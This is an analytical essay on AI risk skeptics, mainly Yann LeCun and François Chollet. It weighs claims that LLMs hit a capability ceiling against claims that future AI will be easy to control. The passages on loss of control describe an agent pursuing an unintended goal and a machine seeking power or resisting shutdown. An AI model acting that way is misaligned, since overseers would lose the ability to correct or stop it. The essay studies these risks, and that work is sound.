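# Prominent AI risk skeptics on the limits of current AI and the control of future AI

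## Two claims about two different kinds of machine

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and New York University professor who helped make neural networks practical. He is among the best-known critics of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In his slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard on 28 March 2024 while also working for Meta, LeCun wrote that LLMs "are not controllable" and "can not approach human-level intelligence". He proposes replacing them with systems that would be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He made the same contrast in a Paris talk in February 2025, which the linguistics blog Language Log transcribed under the title *AMI not AGI?*. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated in September 2025 that LLMs are not controllable.

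LeCun makes two claims. The *ceiling claim* is that present methods, chiefly LLMs, cannot reach general intelligence however far developers scale them. The *control claim* is that future general AI systems would be easy to keep under human control, or that doing so would take ordinary engineering. Together, the claims are reassuring because they imply that today's machines are too limited to be a grave danger and that future ones will do as people intend. Anyone can test existing machines for evidence of the ceiling claim, but the control claim is about machines that nobody has built.

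### What the ceiling claim rules out

Knowing roughly how developers make an LLM helps explain what LeCun and others think is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in stages. Developers first gather and filter an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network receives stretches of this text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

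Developers then make the network useful through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that led to outputs people preferred or, in mathematics and programming, outputs a checker marked correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nobody writes the rules for the model's behaviour at any stage, and developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training produces.

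The ceiling claim is about where this process can lead. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues offers a workable standard for "general intelligence": a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. LLMs could improve every year and still never meet that standard. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who accepts the ceiling claim, made this point in June 2026, when he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) regretting that he had called himself a "plateau-ist". He observed that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world. His corrected claim is that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at certain other things that are essential.

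The correction makes the claim more accurate but harder to test. LeCun's 2024 slides list mathematics among the things LLMs are not good at. Bengio and colleagues report that a year later, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. This result counts against LeCun's example but does not settle the ceiling claim, because its supporters can answer that mathematics was never the essential thing. The claim has content only to the extent that they say in advance what the essential thing is.

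They also differ over how much of current practice they reject. A commenter on Byrnes's post distinguished three positions. The first is that merely enlarging the current set-up will fall short. The second is that a transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) will fall short if it learns only to predict language, though it might succeed with other data or objectives. The third is that a language model will fall short if it is a transformer, though another design or training process might succeed. The narrowest of these positions is compatible with a general system emerging from a modest change to current methods. Byrnes goes well beyond all three, while LeCun wants to keep neural networks but abandon token prediction as the basis of intelligence. Byrnes notes that people's reasons also vary, since some think LLMs are built wrongly for the job and others only expect data or computing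 power to run short before LLMs succeed.

### Going beyond the training data

Much of the case for a ceiling depends on how LLMs handle input unlike their training data, which researchers call *out of distribution*. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes it as data that differs statistically from what the model trained on. One common measure of its effect is the gap between a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar data.

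*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) illustrates the idea with a small experiment. Researchers trained a language model from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories that another AI model had generated and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. They then put a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words, and varied that share to control how far the input strayed from anything the model had seen. They chose this artificial setting because it is hard to say what would be truly unfamiliar to an LLM trained on a large part of the internet.

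That difficulty affects the whole argument about the ceiling. If an LLM solves a hard problem, a critic can suspect that something similar was in the training data, and usually neither side can check. There is good evidence that LLMs do worse on unfamiliar material. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, reports that accuracy falls when the language, subject area or task changes, sometimes abruptly when the change is severe, as with highly specialized jargon. But performance on one kind of unfamiliar material may not predict performance on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) followed two families of openly released models through fine-tuning and scored them on several unfamiliar test sets. After controlling for performance on familiar data, it found that doing well on one unfamiliar set sometimes went with doing well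 on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model. A single striking success or failure is therefore weak evidence about an LLM's general ability.

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, makes the broader claim that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they blend between their training examples. If he is right, the method itself limits what they can do, and no list of test results is needed to establish that limit.

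### What it would mean to control a general system

The control claim needs the same care because people use the word "control" loosely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises writing on the subject for often failing to explain what control is or what exactly people would lose. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. They define *alignment* as the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A system can therefore be badly aligned and still under control, as long as its operators can notice the problem and switch it off, and it can be well aligned even if nobody could stop it.

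*Loss of control* has a looser and a stricter sense. In the looser sense, people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this description from the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues use the stricter sense, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of what they depend on. The critics of LLMs and their opponents are mainly concerned with the case where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

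A system might come to act that way, against its makers' wishes, because they gave it a goal that only approximates what they want, or because it drew the wrong lesson from suitable training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It could still get through the level, but it wasn't pursuing the goal its trainers had in mind. Generalization out of distribution therefore affects both what a system aims at and how much it can do, and a machine could generalize well in one respect and poorly in the other.

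Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The ceiling claim, if true, offers reassurance about the capabilities of LLMs. It offers none about a successor, a general AI built by other methods, because that system would have the capabilities by definition. The control claim therefore has to show that the successor's propensities or the restraints around it would prevent a loss of control.

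The claim that control will be easy is also stronger than optimism, because someone can expect control to be hard and still think that research will probably succeed in time. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic about the problem. But his essay, *Alignment is not solved*, described aligning a superintelligence, whose actions people would often no longer understand, as an unsolved problem that might prove extremely difficult.

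### Far off, incoherent or controllable

LeCun closed the Harvard lecture with a series of questions and answers, three of which are easily confused. He said that human-level AI will arrive in "years to decades" and that "there is no such thing" as artificial general intelligence. Only his answer about long-term risks is the control claim. In it, he said that robots will not take over and that the new systems "will be made subservient to humans".

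General AI that arrives in 2050 may be as hard to stop as general AI that arrives in 2030, though the delay would give people time to prepare. The ceiling claim also doesn't obviously imply a long delay. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants for argument's sake that general AI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have already lasted. In the rule's usual mathematical form, a period that has run for *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of running at least *t* more, so it has a 25% chance of ending within *a*/3 years. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a 25% chance of an equal breakthrough within three years. A breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which he dates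 to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years. An estimate from a single past interval is very rough, and he offers it more as a reply to confidence in a long wait than as a forecast. LeCun's position does not seem to depend on a long wait. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said he expected a new kind of AI architecture, perhaps free of the present limitations, to emerge within three to five years.

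The complaint that general intelligence is a confused idea does even less to settle the question of control. LeCun argues that human intelligence is itself quite specialized, and in the Paris talk he called "AGI" a misnomer and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead. Yet he also states in the Harvard slides that machines will without question surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. The question of whether people could stop such machines arises whatever the machines are called.

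### Four positions and three questions

A person can accept or reject each claim separately, and each of the four combinations has a defender. LeCun accepts both. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), accepts the ceiling claim and rejects the control claim. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in "AI is easy to control", assert the control claim without relying on the ceiling claim. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Evan Hubinger represents those who reject both claims. He wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and works at Anthropic, which is building ever more general systems out of language models.

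LeCun considers today's AI uncontrollable and tomorrow's far more powerful AI safe. These claims are consistent because they concern different kinds of machine. The essay *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that he agrees with many safety researchers that LLMs cannot be controlled but, unlike them, thinks LLMs are too weak for this to be a threat. However, neither claim supports the other. Even a proof that LLMs will never reach general intelligence would not show how a different kind of machine would behave.

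Three questions remain about the critics who expect little danger. Do they make both claims themselves, or have others combined the two for them? If they do hold both, does the ceiling claim give them any reason to believe the control claim? And does their low estimate of the risk depend on a successor whose safety nobody has yet shown? LeCun's Harvard slides suggest part of an answer to the third question, since his list of unsolved problems includes how to prevent bad plans when the machine's picture of the world is inaccurate.

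## Yann LeCun: language models will fail and their replacement will be safe by design

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, LeCun argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI, and described the machine he would build instead. He has maintained both points since, in blunter language. On The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025 (*Yann LeCun*, 2025), he called the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs further "complete bullshit". In April 2026, he said much the same of the hundreds of billions of dollars investors have staked on it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

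In a session at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, LeCun complained that a soundbite had distorted his view of LLMs. He said they are a dead end only for someone who wants human-level AI, and that later systems will still need them to turn thoughts into language, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

### What text leaves out

LeCun's main complaint is that LLMs lack a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts how an action will change the world. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because he already knows a lot about how objects move, and can foresee that taking a bend too fast may make the car skid. A machine without that knowledge has to learn this by trial and error. LLMs are trained on text about bends and skids, but LeCun thinks most of what people know about the physical world was never written down, because everyone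 learns it as a baby and nobody needs to be told.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun compared the amount of data used to train an LLM with the amount a four-year-old has seen. The LLM was trained on 10 trillion tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone, some 50 times as much as the LLM.

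In a March 2024 interview with LeCun, the podcaster Lex Fridman objected that text is compressed, so a byte of it may be worth far more than a byte of video. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun grants this but thinks it helps his case, because a system that learns by prediction learns from repetition and regularity in its data, and compressed data has less of both. The exchange suggests that the kind of data matters more to his argument than the amount. By July 2025 he was telling the summit audience that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the biggest LLMs have read, rather than the 50 times more he had claimed earlier, but he drew the same conclusion.

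LeCun says that he and his colleagues tried for about ten years to train the same sort of network on video and failed. An LLM handles uncertainty about the next word by giving every word in a finite vocabulary a probability, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, for example, no system can predict the texture of a carpet that has not yet come into view. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the video into an abstract summary that omits unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a windy street, and predicts only how the summary will change. LeCun told Fridman of preliminary results in which a JEPA trained on video could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

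### Answering without searching

LeCun also objects to how LLMs produce answers. An LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so each token takes the same amount of computation whether the question is trivial or unanswerable. A person with a hard problem thinks for longer, imagines several courses of action and compares where they lead. LeCun calls this search and says that an LLM, which does not search, can only reproduce plans like those in its training data. When Fridman asked whether an LLM could plan a journey from New York to Paris, LeCun agreed that it could, down to the level of detail that people put into words, but he did not think it could plan for a situation it had never encountered.

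Developers have since found partial answers to this. A model that writes out intermediate steps uses more computation on harder questions, because the total grows with the number of tokens. Other systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun discussed these methods in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the senior Google executive James Manyika for a journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He accepted that generating and selecting answers is a form of search, though a very primitive one, and said that systems which do it are "no longer pure LLMs". He had made a similar argument at the summit, where he said that something will reach human-level intelligence but that people will no longer be able to call it an LLM.

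This makes the ceiling claim harder to refute but less informative. If every successful addition to an LLM turns it into something else, then LLMs fall short by definition. LeCun's more substantial prediction is that the search has to take place among abstract representations rather than strings of words. A general system that reasoned in words would refute it.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs fits on one line of a slide. Suppose that each token an LLM produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

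P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance. Making *e* ten times smaller only allows answers about ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

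| Length of answer | Chance it is correct if e = 0.001 | Chance it is correct if e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. If they are independent, the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before. LeCun told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption". The formula also treats a single wrong token as ruining everything after it, though a mathematician who writes a false line can notice it, correct it and finish the proof. LLM-based systems needed long chains of correct reasoning for their gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. Either their error rate per token is now tiny or they recover from mistakes, and in both cases the formula is no longer evidence of a limit at the lengths needed for hard problems.

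When Fridman suggested that good training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun turned to a different argument. He said developers can fine-tune a model on the most common questions, perhaps 80% of those people ask, but the rest form a long tail too varied for any training set to cover. He gave the example of users who add a random-looking string of characters to a prompt, or translate a few words into another language, and get nonsense from a model that had answered the original question well. This argument is stronger than the formula because it doesn't depend on how errors accumulate. It is a version of the out-of-distribution problem, so it depends instead on how far training on some unusual prompts helps with others.

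On the same slide, LeCun uses the formula to show both that LLMs are incapable and that they are uncontrollable. He can do both because "correct" has two meanings. The formula implies that LLMs will get long answers wrong if "correct" means accurate, and that they will sooner or later say or do something harmful if it means acceptable to the people in charge. But the two error rates need not be equal. Training might make a model accurate over very long tasks and still leave it prone to harmful actions, and LeCun gives no reason on the slide to rule out such a model, which would be both capable and uncontrollable.

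### Choosing actions by their predicted results

LeCun calls his alternative *objective-driven AI*. Developers train an LLM in the hope that good answers will become likely ones. An objective-driven system would instead consider many possible actions, use a world model to predict where each would lead, and carry out those whose predicted results best satisfied the goals and limits people had given it. Engineers call this method model-predictive control, and LeCun points out that they have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. In the classical version, engineers write down the equations of motion and a cost function, which scores how bad each outcome would be, whereas in LeCun's version neural networks learn the world model and part of the cost function from experience.

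Suppose that a household robot has to fetch a cup of coffee while a child plays in the hallway. Following the procedure in LeCun's 2022 paper and 2024 slides, the robot would go through these steps:

1. The perception module turns the camera images into an abstract description of the present state of the world, including where the coffee and the child are.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of movements.
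3. The world model predicts the state that would follow the first movement, then the state that would follow the second, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. The cost module scores the predictions. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal of delivering the coffee. Guardrail costs penalize harmful states, such as a collision with the child, at every step along the way.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds no cheaper plan.
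6. The robot makes the first movement, or the first few, then looks again and plans afresh.

If s(t) is the predicted state after *t* steps and *T* is the last step, the robot is looking for the actions that minimize

task cost of s(T) + guardrail cost of s(1) + guardrail cost of s(2) + … + guardrail cost of s(T)

The guardrail costs cover the whole sequence so that the robot cannot reach a good result by a harmful route. A conversational system would work the same way, except that its action would be a reply. It would search for the abstract content of a good answer, then pass that content to a fairly simple language model to put into words.

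This is why LeCun says the new systems will be safe by design and not by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes an LLM less likely to misbehave on prompts like those it was trained on, but a strange enough prompt can undo that. A guardrail in an objective-driven system would apply every time the system planned an action, however strange the request. The designers would not have to foresee each dangerous situation, as long as the world model could recognize it.

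### Guardrails as costs and as constraints

In the 2024 slides, guardrails are fixed terms in the total cost that the system minimizes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month, LeCun said that guardrails could "guarantee" a minimum that makes a system non-dangerous. A cost term cannot guarantee that by itself, because a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh it. A guarantee would need a constraint, which rules out any plan that violates it.

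Suppose the robot's straight route has a task cost of 2 but knocks the child over, which adds a guardrail cost of 100, while a detour has a task cost of 5 and harms nobody. The robot takes the detour, because its total cost is 5 rather than 102. But if a closed door blocks the detour and the designers have set the cost of failing to deliver the coffee at 150, the robot knocks the child over, because 102 is less than 150. A true constraint would rule out that plan however high the cost of failing to deliver the coffee, and the robot would stay where it was. Costs therefore keep the system safe only if their relative sizes are right for every situation it may meet. Constraints avoid that problem, but they too apply to predicted states, so they cannot exclude a harm that the world model fails to predict.

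In the 2022 paper, LeCun divides the cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the system's current discomfort, while the critic is a trainable network that predicts future discomfort. A robot's intrinsic cost might include the equivalents of pain and hunger, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and distress at human suffering. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary that his employer, Meta AI, published four months earlier, also includes violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, because the system might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

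Another part of the design, the configurator, divides a task into subgoals and adjusts how much weight each cost receives. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and does not specify how it would learn to do this. He warns that if it could adjust the hard-wired costs in complicated ways, the basic drives, among which he counts safety guardrails, might become difficult to control. Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the main difficulty is the intrinsic cost itself.

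Planning is also slow, so LeCun wants the system to turn practised plans into habits. A separate network would learn to imitate the planner's actions, and could then respond directly to what the system perceived, as an experienced driver does. In this mode, the system would act without using the world model or the costs. The guardrails would influence its habits only through the plans the network had copied, which brings back some of the dependence on training that LeCun objects to in LLMs.

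### No drive to dominate

LeCun was confident that people could control AI before he proposed this design. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which does not mention language models. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence, in their view, is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals, survival above all. AI systems have not been through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

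The essay supports this by comparing species. Orangutans are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun made the same case to Fridman five years later, adding that the drive is hard-wired in baboons, chimpanzees and wolves, which are social species. He said that developers have every incentive to make AI systems submissive.

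The argument is a good reply to the claim that a machine will want power simply because it is clever. It is weaker against the worry that a machine might seek power, or resist being switched off, because doing so would help it achieve some other goal. A machine could do this without any instinct for dominance if people had specified its goal badly and it was intelligent enough to pursue it. Zador and LeCun assume that the machine's goals will be the ones people set, which their opponents dispute.

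They think controllable machines could still do harm. They expect armies to use AI as a weapon and imagine a third world war fought by superintelligent robots. Even then, they write, the robots "will remain under our command", and people will have only themselves to blame.

### Gradual progress and jet engines

LeCun is also confident because he expects AI to develop slowly, with many groups working on it at once. He expects researchers to build systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot first, then work upwards, adding guardrails and learning how to design them as they go. He told Fridman that people who fear a catastrophe instead picture superintelligence arriving as an event, in which someone discovers the secret, turns on a machine and loses control of it. If one group's system does go rogue, he thinks others can use their well-behaved systems against it, which he described as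 "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

He applied the same reasoning to manipulation, arguing that if a hostile government built an AI to win over American voters, the voters' own AI assistants would be at least as clever and would filter out its messages like spam. When Fridman asked whether a breakthrough might instead give one side a decisive lead, as nuclear weapons did, LeCun did not think so, because he expects continuous progress with countermeasures close behind each advance. This defence works only if no system gets far ahead of the rest and the defending systems are themselves under control, so it cannot show that those systems will be under control.

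LeCun's most frequent argument is an analogy with jet engines. A modern airliner can fly halfway around the world on two of them, although they are extremely complicated and run for hours at very high temperatures. Engineers achieved this by refining the designs over decades, not by discovering a general principle of engine safety or proving a theorem. LeCun says that engine makers have no separate safety group because a better engine is a safer one. He expects AI guardrails to improve in the same way. A faulty guardrail will sometimes cause a system to do something unexpected, and engineers will correct it. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

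This view is more modest than the phrase "safe by design" suggests. LeCun told Fridman to expect no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety. In his account, the design gives engineers a specific place to put safety rules, and they learn through use which rules are needed. That can work if the early failures are small enough to survive, people notice them, and the system lets its makers correct it. Jet engines have always met the last condition because they have no goals that a repair might interfere with.

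LeCun defended the comparison again at the summit in 2025. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out that governments regulate aviation strictly and AI hardly at all. Digital Watch reported that LeCun also acknowledged that designing objectives and guardrails to keep AI systems from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem".

### A successor for unfamiliar situations

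LeCun wants the new systems to handle unfamiliar situations, where he says LLMs fail, so he does not expect their safety to come from limited abilities. The 2022 paper opens with the question of how most people know what to do in situations they have never encountered, and his answer is that they have world models. Meta's summary gives the example of a new driver who has never driven on snow but knows that snow is slippery and that aggressive driving could cause a skid. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may face, whereas a system with a world model could plan a sequence of actions in a new situation, as people do.

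He also told Manyika, as he had told his Harvard audience, that there was "no question" machines would one day match humans in all domains, though he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. His estimates of when this will happen have varied. He told Fridman in 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much more. At the 2025 summit he said it might happen within the next decade, and at Brown in 2026 he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path.

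Safety in this design depends on the same ability to generalize. A guardrail can penalize only the harm that the world model predicts, so the robot must foresee a collision in a hallway it has never seen as reliably as in the ones where it trained. LeCun considers this reliance on prediction an advantage. He says a system without a world model cannot know what its actions will do, and at Brown he warned that today's LLM-based agents might be dangerous for that reason. But a planner that can get around unexpected obstacles can do so whether or not its goal is good. In the 2022 paper, LeCun recommends giving a system objectives instead of fixed behaviours because it can then adapt to meet them when conditions change.

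When Manyika asked whether AI would one day make discoveries by itself or always be a tool for scientists, LeCun said it would be a tool for a long time and compared AI systems to a staff of research assistants. He said that it is great to work with people who are smarter than you, and that "we will still be their boss" because people build these tools to help themselves and will go on telling them what to do. This explains why people would want to remain in charge, but not how they would do so if a system far more capable than they are had the wrong objective. LeCun relies on the guardrails for that.

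LeCun has made both claims himself, and he says openly that the claim about control applies to a new kind of machine. How far he thinks one claim supports the other is less clear. At the summit, Thompson suggested that LeCun's optimism seemed to stem from a belief that LLMs would never become all-powerful. LeCun agreed, but the optimism he then described was confidence that other systems would match or surpass human intelligence in nearly every domain. If that is what he is optimistic about, the weakness of LLMs can reassure people only until those systems arrive.

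LeCun is now trying to build a replacement for language models. He left Meta in late 2025 and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris company that develops world models. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to the Observer. He told a technology conference in June that its approach might lead to systems that can anticipate the results of their own actions, plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year.

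## François Chollet and the argument that neural networks only interpolate

LeCun thinks LLMs learn from the wrong data and don't search for their answers. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, objects to the way LLMs learn. In June 2024, he told the physicist Sean Carroll on Carroll's Mindscape podcast that neural networks learn by fitting curves to data, and that curve fitting is "a very, very low intelligence type of learning".

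### Fitting a curve

Training adjusts a network's weights until a smooth surface passes close to the training examples. Chollet compares this surface to a napkin, except that it sits in a space of thousands of dimensions, where different directions stand for different aspects of meaning. The network answers a question by locating it on the surface. Between training examples, the surface gives a sensible blend of the nearby answers. Far from them, its shape is more or less arbitrary because there was no data to constrain it.

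The same thing happens with a single dimension. Suppose a program has to learn the sine function, a regular wave, from its values at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. One smooth curve through those five points is

height = 1 − 1.2288u² + 0.2288u⁴, where u = (angle − 90) / 90

Between 0° and 180°, this curve is never wrong by more than about 0.002. Outside that range it soon becomes useless.

| Angle | True sine | Fitted curve |
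|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 210° | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| 270° | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 360° | 0.00 | 8.47 |
| 450° | 1.00 | 39.9 |

More examples between 0° and 180° would improve the curve there, but they would not show that the wave repeats. A neural network would go wrong in a different way outside that range, often by continuing in a nearly straight line. Someone who knows that the wave repeats every 360° can find the sine of 450° by looking up the sine of 90°. Chollet calls a rule like this, written out exactly, a symbolic program. He told Carroll that developers cannot put such programs into an LLM and can only give it more data points.

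He thinks this explains why correcting LLMs takes so much work. AI companies employ thousands of people to write or rate answers to questions their models get wrong, and each correction fixes the model's behaviour only on that question and similar ones. When absurd AI answers were appearing at the top of Google's search results, Chollet pointed out that they tended to come from unusual queries, for which there was little training data. With a truly intelligent system, he said, people would explain the mistake once and the system would apply the correction to every similar case.

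Chollet also argues that LLMs seem creative because nobody has seen all of their training data, so a blend of existing material can look new.

### Inside or outside the data

Mathematicians usually define interpolation more strictly. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued that by this definition interpolation almost never happens when the data has more than about 100 dimensions.

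A rough calculation shows why. To be inside the hull, a new example must at least fall between the lowest and highest training values on every dimension. With 1,000 training examples, a new one from the same source has a 999/1001 chance of doing so on any one dimension. If the dimensions are independent, its chance of doing so on all *d* of them is

(999/1001)^d

This chance is 82% for 100 dimensions, 14% for 1,000 and about two in a billion for 10,000, the number of pixels in a 100-by-100-pixel grey image. The hull is smaller than the box this calculation describes, so the real chance is lower still. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent, so the calculation is too pessimistic for them, but Balestriero and his co-authors reached the same conclusion from both experiments and theory.

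Yet networks often do well on new images, so either they routinely extrapolate successfully or the convex hull is the wrong test. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the usual convex-hull definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a network will generalize. A year earlier, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had used the same definition and observed that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. LeCun shares Chollet's low opinion of LLMs, but he helped refute the most literal version of Chollet's argument for that opinion.

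Chollet means a different kind of interpolation. He told Carroll that curve fitting confines a system to the convex hull of its "latent space representations", the internal descriptions that a network computes from its input. A video of a face turning from left to right might have a million pixels in each frame, but only the angle of the head changes. The frames therefore lie along a curve in the space of possible images. Mathematicians call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold. A network that has learned the manifold can move along it to a new angle, and Chollet would call that interpolation even if the new frame's pixel values lie outside the convex hull of the old ones.

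Some evidence supports Chollet on this. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer of typical networks, which holds a network's final internal description before it gives an answer. In that layer, most of the test examples lay inside the convex hull of the training examples, but how close a test example was to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that typical networks do seem to interpolate.

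This reply saves the thesis, but it makes the limit harder to locate, because whether two problems are close together now depends on how the network represents them. If a network had learned from some other task to subtract 360° from large angles, it would represent 450° the same way as 90° and get the sine right while still interpolating. A network with sufficiently good internal representations might solve problems that look entirely new to people, so saying that networks "only interpolate" does not establish which problems they cannot solve. Establishing that requires testing them on problems that are new to them.

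### Measuring how quickly a system learns

Chollet had already designed one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical apparatus, which comes from a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the definition is roughly

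intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × how far the task differs from past experience) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The definition covers a range of tasks because a system might learn quickly in one narrow area and nowhere else.

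The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task includes a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. In one type of task, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that the enclosed areas are yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A nearly correct grid earns no credit, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Chollet tried to make the tasks depend only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, so that training on a large amount of text would not be enough to succeed.

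ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the tasks more complex. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, instead consists of hundreds of original turn-based games. They have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests. A player has to experiment to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then win.

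The third version also measures efficiency directly, by counting actions. The technology site The Decoder explained that the score depends on the square of a system's efficiency relative to a person's. If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a system failed to finish levels or that it finished some using far more actions than the human benchmark.

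The human benchmark has become easier to meet since the launch. It was originally the second-best human player on each level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reported that luck had too much influence on such a demanding standard. In at least one level, an unlucky first choice could make it impossible to achieve the lowest number of actions, however well someone played afterwards. By September 2026, the foundation was using the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

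### From near zero to full marks

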